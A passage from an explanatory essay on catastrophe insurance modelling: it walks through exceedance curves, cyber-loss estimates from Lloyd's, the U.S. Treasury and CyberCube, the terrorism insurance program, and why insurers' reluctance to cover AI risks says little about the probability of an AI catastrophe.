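Under the policy terms, the insurer pays a third of the damage from the moderate storm but five-sixths of the damage from the other two.

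To find the return period for a loss, the modeler adds up the probabilities of all the storms that cost at least that much. Only the extreme storm costs the insurer $1.25 billion, so a loss that large happens about once in 500 years. Two storms cost $400 million or more, with a combined chance of 1.2% a year, or about once in 83 years. A loss of at least $25 million happens about once in 19 years. Insurers call the graph of these results an exceedance curve. They also calculate the expected loss, which they call the average annual loss:

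(4% × $25 million) + (1% × $400 million) + (0.2% × $1.25 billion) = $7.5 million

The insurer could cover that average by charging $750 per house, before its costs and profit. But the extreme storm would use up 167 years of those premiums at once, so the insurer also needs capital or reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

Insurers' models simulate tens of thousands of storms. They produce two kinds of loss curve, one for the largest single event in a year and another for all the year's events combined. If two storms each cost $20 billion in the same year, that year counts as a $20 billion loss on the first curve and a $40 billion loss on the second. Only the first curve can be compared with a threshold for a single incident, such as California's.

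### Why cyberattacks are harder to model than hurricanes

Insurers came to trust hurricane models after Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992. Within hours, one modeling firm estimated that insured losses could exceed $13 billion, far more than most insurers expected. The final figure was about $15.5 billion, and several insurers went bankrupt. No cyber model has been tested in a comparable way, because no cyberattack has caused insured losses on that scale.

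Cyber models follow the same steps as hurricane models but have weaker evidence for each. Meteorologists use more than 150 years of storm records and atmospheric physics to simulate storms that haven't happened. Cyber modelers have less than 30 years of records, the totals in those records are doubtful, and attackers change their methods when defenders improve.

Insurers also know the address of every house they cover, but they seldom know every program, cloud service and supplier that a client depends on. A hurricane in Florida doesn't damage houses in Japan, so a reinsurer can cover both places and expect to pay for only one at a time. A computer worm can reach both places within an hour, so the reinsurer may have to pay for both at once.

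The policy terms are also less certain. Insurers refused to cover the drug company Merck's losses from the NotPetya cyberattack, arguing that it was an act of war, but American courts sided with Merck. Since 2023 Lloyd's has required its members to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. A state-backed attack that disabled the power grid could therefore cost insurers much less than it cost the economy.

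### Published estimates of cyber catastrophes

The largest well-known figure comes from Lloyd's, which sells cyber insurance and benefits when companies worry about attacks. In October 2023 it estimated that a hypothetical cyberattack on a major payments system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion in lost output over five years, most of it uninsured. The figure is a weighted average of three versions of the attack, which cost between $2.2 trillion and $16 trillion.

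The $3.5 trillion is an estimate of the average loss if an attack happens. Even the mildest version costs $2.2 trillion, so the average can't include the chance that no attack happens. The worst version can have a weight of at most about 9%, because any more would push the average above $3.5 trillion.

In 2023, the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter compared three commercial cyber models. Their estimates of the insured loss expected once in 200 years across the worldwide cyber insurance market ranged from about $16 billion to $33 billion. This twofold difference is small compared with other disagreements about cyber losses, but the three modeling firms rely on much the same short history, so they could share the same mistakes.

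The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives more detailed results. Officials used a cyber modeling tool to simulate three attacks on sample portfolios they built from policies that American insurers sold in 2024. The results cover only insured losses.

| Simulated attack | Insurers in the portfolio | Average annual loss | Less extreme loss | 1-in-1,000-year loss |
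|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware at an email provider | 23 small | $20.5 million | $51.6 million (1 in 20 years) | $1.7 billion |
| Mass cancellation of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity | 13 larger | $117.8 million | $1.6 billion (1 in 50 years) | $13.9 billion |
| Ransomware worm in a widely used operating system | 61 of all sizes | $238.9 million | $3.3 billion (1 in 100 years) | $49.2 billion |

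The portfolios differ in size, so the rows don't show which attack is worst. The return periods also depend on the tool's assumptions about how often such attacks happen, and the Treasury doesn't explain those assumptions.

Rare losses account for much of the average. A 0.1% yearly chance of losing at least $49.2 billion adds at least $49 million to the average annual loss from the worm, or a fifth of the total. That part of the estimate comes from the ten worst of the Treasury's 10,000 simulations. Running a million simulations would reduce random variation in the result, but it would not correct any errors in the assumptions.

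Converting insured losses into total losses adds another large uncertainty. The Treasury cites estimates that the WannaCry worm cost $4 billion in 2017, of which $60 million, or 1.5%, was insured. In the mildest variant of Business Blackout, about 9% of the five-year loss is insured. If insurers' $49.2 billion loss from the simulated worm were 9% of the total, the total would be about $550 billion; at 1.5%, it would be $3.3 trillion. The 1.5% is probably too low now, because companies buy far more cyber insurance than they did in 2017. But with a range this wide, an insured loss alone is a poor guide to whether an attack would meet OpenAI's threshold.

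### How modelers responded to Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that insurers had to consider whether their prices were out of date. Most cyber policies last 12 months, so an insurer may be unable to change a policy's price until it expires. One speaker quoted by Insurance Times said past claims were no longer a sufficient guide to future ones, because the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it had shrunk from months to minutes.

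CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) describes the danger mainly as more frequent and more severe losses of familiar kinds. CyberCube, which sells cyber models to insurers, compares it with 2019, when a serious Windows flaw and the spread of rented ransomware tools led to a surge in claims. The US industry's average loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, rose by 30 percentage points. Insurers saw the full effect only when they published their annual accounts early the next year.

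CyberCube's existing model allowed for sudden changes of this kind. It assigned a 25% chance to the loss ratio exceeding an insurer's plan by 10 points, a 10% chance to 20 points, and a few percent to 30 points. The insurers that reported to the Treasury earned $4.79 billion in cyber premiums in 2024, so exceeding their plans by 30 points would cost them about $1.4 billion. That loss would make for a bad year, but it would be far smaller than what AI companies call a catastrophe.

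Others worry more about a single failure that affects many customers at once. FDD (2026), a think tank in Washington, told the Treasury that the main problem in cyber insurance is accumulation risk, the danger that one event will trigger claims on many policies. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company but not an AI agent's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once. If thousands of companies build their products on the same few AI models, a flaw in one model could cause losses at many of them at once, even without an attacker.

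The evidence from 2026 fits CyberCube's view better so far. The surge in breaches that security firms reported in October consisted of many separate attacks. November's Microsoft outage hit many companies at once but caused fairly small insured losses. This is weak evidence against a shared failure, though, because modelers expect such failures to be rare. CyberCube itself allows for an abrupt change in the risk of catastrophe as well as a rise in everyday claims.

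### Pricing an invented terrorist attack

American insurers already have to estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program to bring them back. Under the program, if the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses exceed $200 million, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its eligible premiums from the year before. The government then pays 80% of its losses above that.

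An insurer with $1 billion in eligible premiums and $700 million in claims, for instance, would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million. It would pay $300 million in total, and the government would pay the other $400 million. The program covers no more than $100 billion of losses a year.

To estimate what it might owe, the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack each year and asks insurers how much they would have to pay. Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but small insurers, according to Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond.

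The scenarios are specific. In one, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a stated quantity of radioactive cesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the wind blowing northeast. An insurer could use these details to look up which of its customers were in the path of the contamination.

For 2026 the Treasury chose an attack on data centers in Ashburn, Virginia. Terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel over the buildings, and at about the same time they release malware against a large cloud provider. Insurers were told to assume that the provider restores service within a week. Their answers add up to the following:

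| Type of loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|
| Property damage and injuries to workers | $1.6 billion |
| Cyber losses | $12.9 billion |
| All losses | $14.6 billion |

Insurers would pay about $5.6 billion, reinsurers $4.1 billion and the government $4.8 billion, which it would later recover through surcharges on commercial insurance. These figures don't add up exactly to the total because insurers estimated the total separately.

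The loss of cloud services costs insurers about eight times as much as the explosion and the injuries. That result depends heavily on the one-week limit, which the Treasury set in advance. Insurers therefore did not have to estimate how long companies would be offline, which is one of the hardest questions in cyber modeling. The total also leaves out liability claims, uninsured losses and the losses of small insurers.

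Carpenter and colleagues estimate a much larger loss, more than $240 billion, for a modeled attack on nuclear power plants that releases a significant amount of radioactive material. That loss would exceed the program's annual limit by at least $140 billion. Analysts can therefore produce a figure in the hundreds of billions of dollars for an event without precedent, but the figure doesn't show that the event is likely, because it covers only the cost of a successful attack.

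Insurers also have a stake in the results. The program expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it, and large estimated losses strengthen the case for keeping the government's support. But insurers estimate losses professionally and lose money when they get them wrong, unlike most other forecasters of catastrophe.

### A similar exercise for AI

In the same 2026 essay, Carpenter and his coauthors propose that the government run a yearly exercise of this kind for AI, in which specialists would write detailed scenarios and insurers would estimate the losses. The terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so even a modest improvement in preparedness could justify the expense. Working through a scenario in detail can also reveal cheap precautions, even if the loss estimate is wrong.

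They acknowledge that an AI disaster, unlike a bomb in Atlanta, could be worldwide and could trigger other disasters. But they reply that many AI disasters would resemble events insurers already study. A week without cloud services costs the same whether a person or an AI system caused it. This is a good argument for using insurers to estimate severity, at least for insured losses. It works less well for a pandemic, where most of the harm would be deaths and lost output that insurers don't pay for.

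The proposal has a more ambitious form in *Dark Speculation*, the 2025 paper in which Carpenter and colleagues propose that insurers estimate the probability of each scenario as well as its cost. They compare two analysts. One uses the scenarios, while the other relies on past events and notices only some of the risks that the scenarios describe. For each risk, the second analyst's error is:

error = (share noticed − 1) × yearly frequency × average loss

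Suppose scenario writers imagine a $200 billion attack, and insurers give it a 0.5% chance each year. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. An analyst who notices only 20% of this risk will underestimate the expected loss by $800 million a year, and will also underestimate how much losses could vary from year to year. In the paper's model, scenarios help most at the beginning, because other analysts gradually learn about the same risks on their own.

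But the formula measures the error against the insurers' estimate, not the true expected loss. If the real chance of the attack were 0.05%, the true expected loss would be $100 million a year. The analyst who said $200 million would be much closer than the insurers who said $1 billion, yet the formula would still give an $800 million underestimate. Carpenter and colleagues admit that imagined disasters offer "no reality check". They allow for mistakes in the estimated losses but assume that the mistakes average out to zero, which won't happen if every insurer relies on the same flawed model or is frightened by the same vivid story.

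Stories can also overlap. An attack on 20 power companies and an attack on 30 could be two versions of the same event, and adding their expected losses would count some of the risk twice. The paper's mathematics requires separate events, but a team that writes a new story every year will find it hard to keep them separate. However many stories the team writes, they will leave out disasters that nobody has imagined.

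The terrorism program provides little evidence that insurers could supply the probabilities. Its yearly exercise has given them practice at estimating the cost of hypothetical attacks, but it has not tested whether they can judge how likely those attacks are. An AI version would be most credible if it also began by estimating only losses.

### What a refusal to insure shows

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the document an American company submits before it sells shares to the public. Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that the company told investors its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) says the warning covers losses beyond insurers'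 capacity or expertise.

A company preparing to sell shares has a strong reason to list every serious risk, because investors may sue over one it left out. Anthropic could truthfully give this warning without having estimated the size or likelihood of a catastrophe.

The insurance available to AI companies is small compared with the harms described in their safety policies. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though sources disputed the amount. $300 million is 0.15% of $200 billion, and it would not cover the largest legal claims so far. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

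Some insurers are also excluding AI risks from ordinary business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which models catastrophes and writes standard policy wording, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Two months earlier, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to exclude them.

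Insurers can have at least three reasons to refuse a risk even when its expected loss is low, so none of this proves that they expect a disaster.

Insurers can pay enormous sums for natural disasters, but those payments are spread over millions of policies and many insurers. Few insurers would risk even $1 billion on a single customer, so a company that could be liable for $200 billion can't buy full cover, even if the chance of such a loss is tiny.

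Insurers also lack reliable data on large AI losses, EconoFact notes. Suppose the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss is between 0.1% and 5%. The expected yearly loss is then between $1 million and $50 million. A cautious insurer will want a premium of at least $50 million, while a customer confident that the risk is low may offer $1 million, so they won't reach a deal even if the customer is right.

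The third is correlation. If an insurer covers 10,000 companies that each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, its expected loss is $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, its 1-in-200-year loss is only about $127 million, because good luck at some companies offsets bad luck at others. If all the companies depend on the same AI model and fail together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $10 billion and otherwise pays nothing. Its expected loss is the same, but it needs nearly 80 times as much money in reserve to cover a 1-in-200-year loss.

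History also suggests that a loss is not necessarily likely just because insurers refuse to cover it. In 1957 American insurers would provide only $60 million of cover for a nuclear reactor, less than 1% of the $7 billion in property damage that officials thought a major accident could cause. Congress had to limit reactor owners' liability and promise government money before the industry could grow. No American reactor accident has since done damage on that scale.

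Terrorism insurance followed a similar course. Insurers withdrew after September 11 but returned with the government's support. The U.S. Treasury estimates that they earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025. No attack in the United States during that time caused losses close to those of 2001.

The terms that insurers offer are more informative than a refusal. OpenAI could buy some cover, but not as much as it might need, which suggests the obstacle is the size of the potential losses or the correlation between them. Insurers probably exclude AI from general liability policies more because they don't know how to price the risk. An insurer that can't price a chatbot's mistakes has good reason to exclude them from a policy whose premium didn't account for them. These exclusions mostly concern everyday claims such as defamation and bad advice, so they are poor evidence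 about catastrophes.

Better data would help with some of these problems. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modeled on the one where pilots report near misses, and notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Such a database would let insurers price everyday failures, but it would help much less with a loss that hits 10,000 companies on the same day, because it would contain no examples until one happened.
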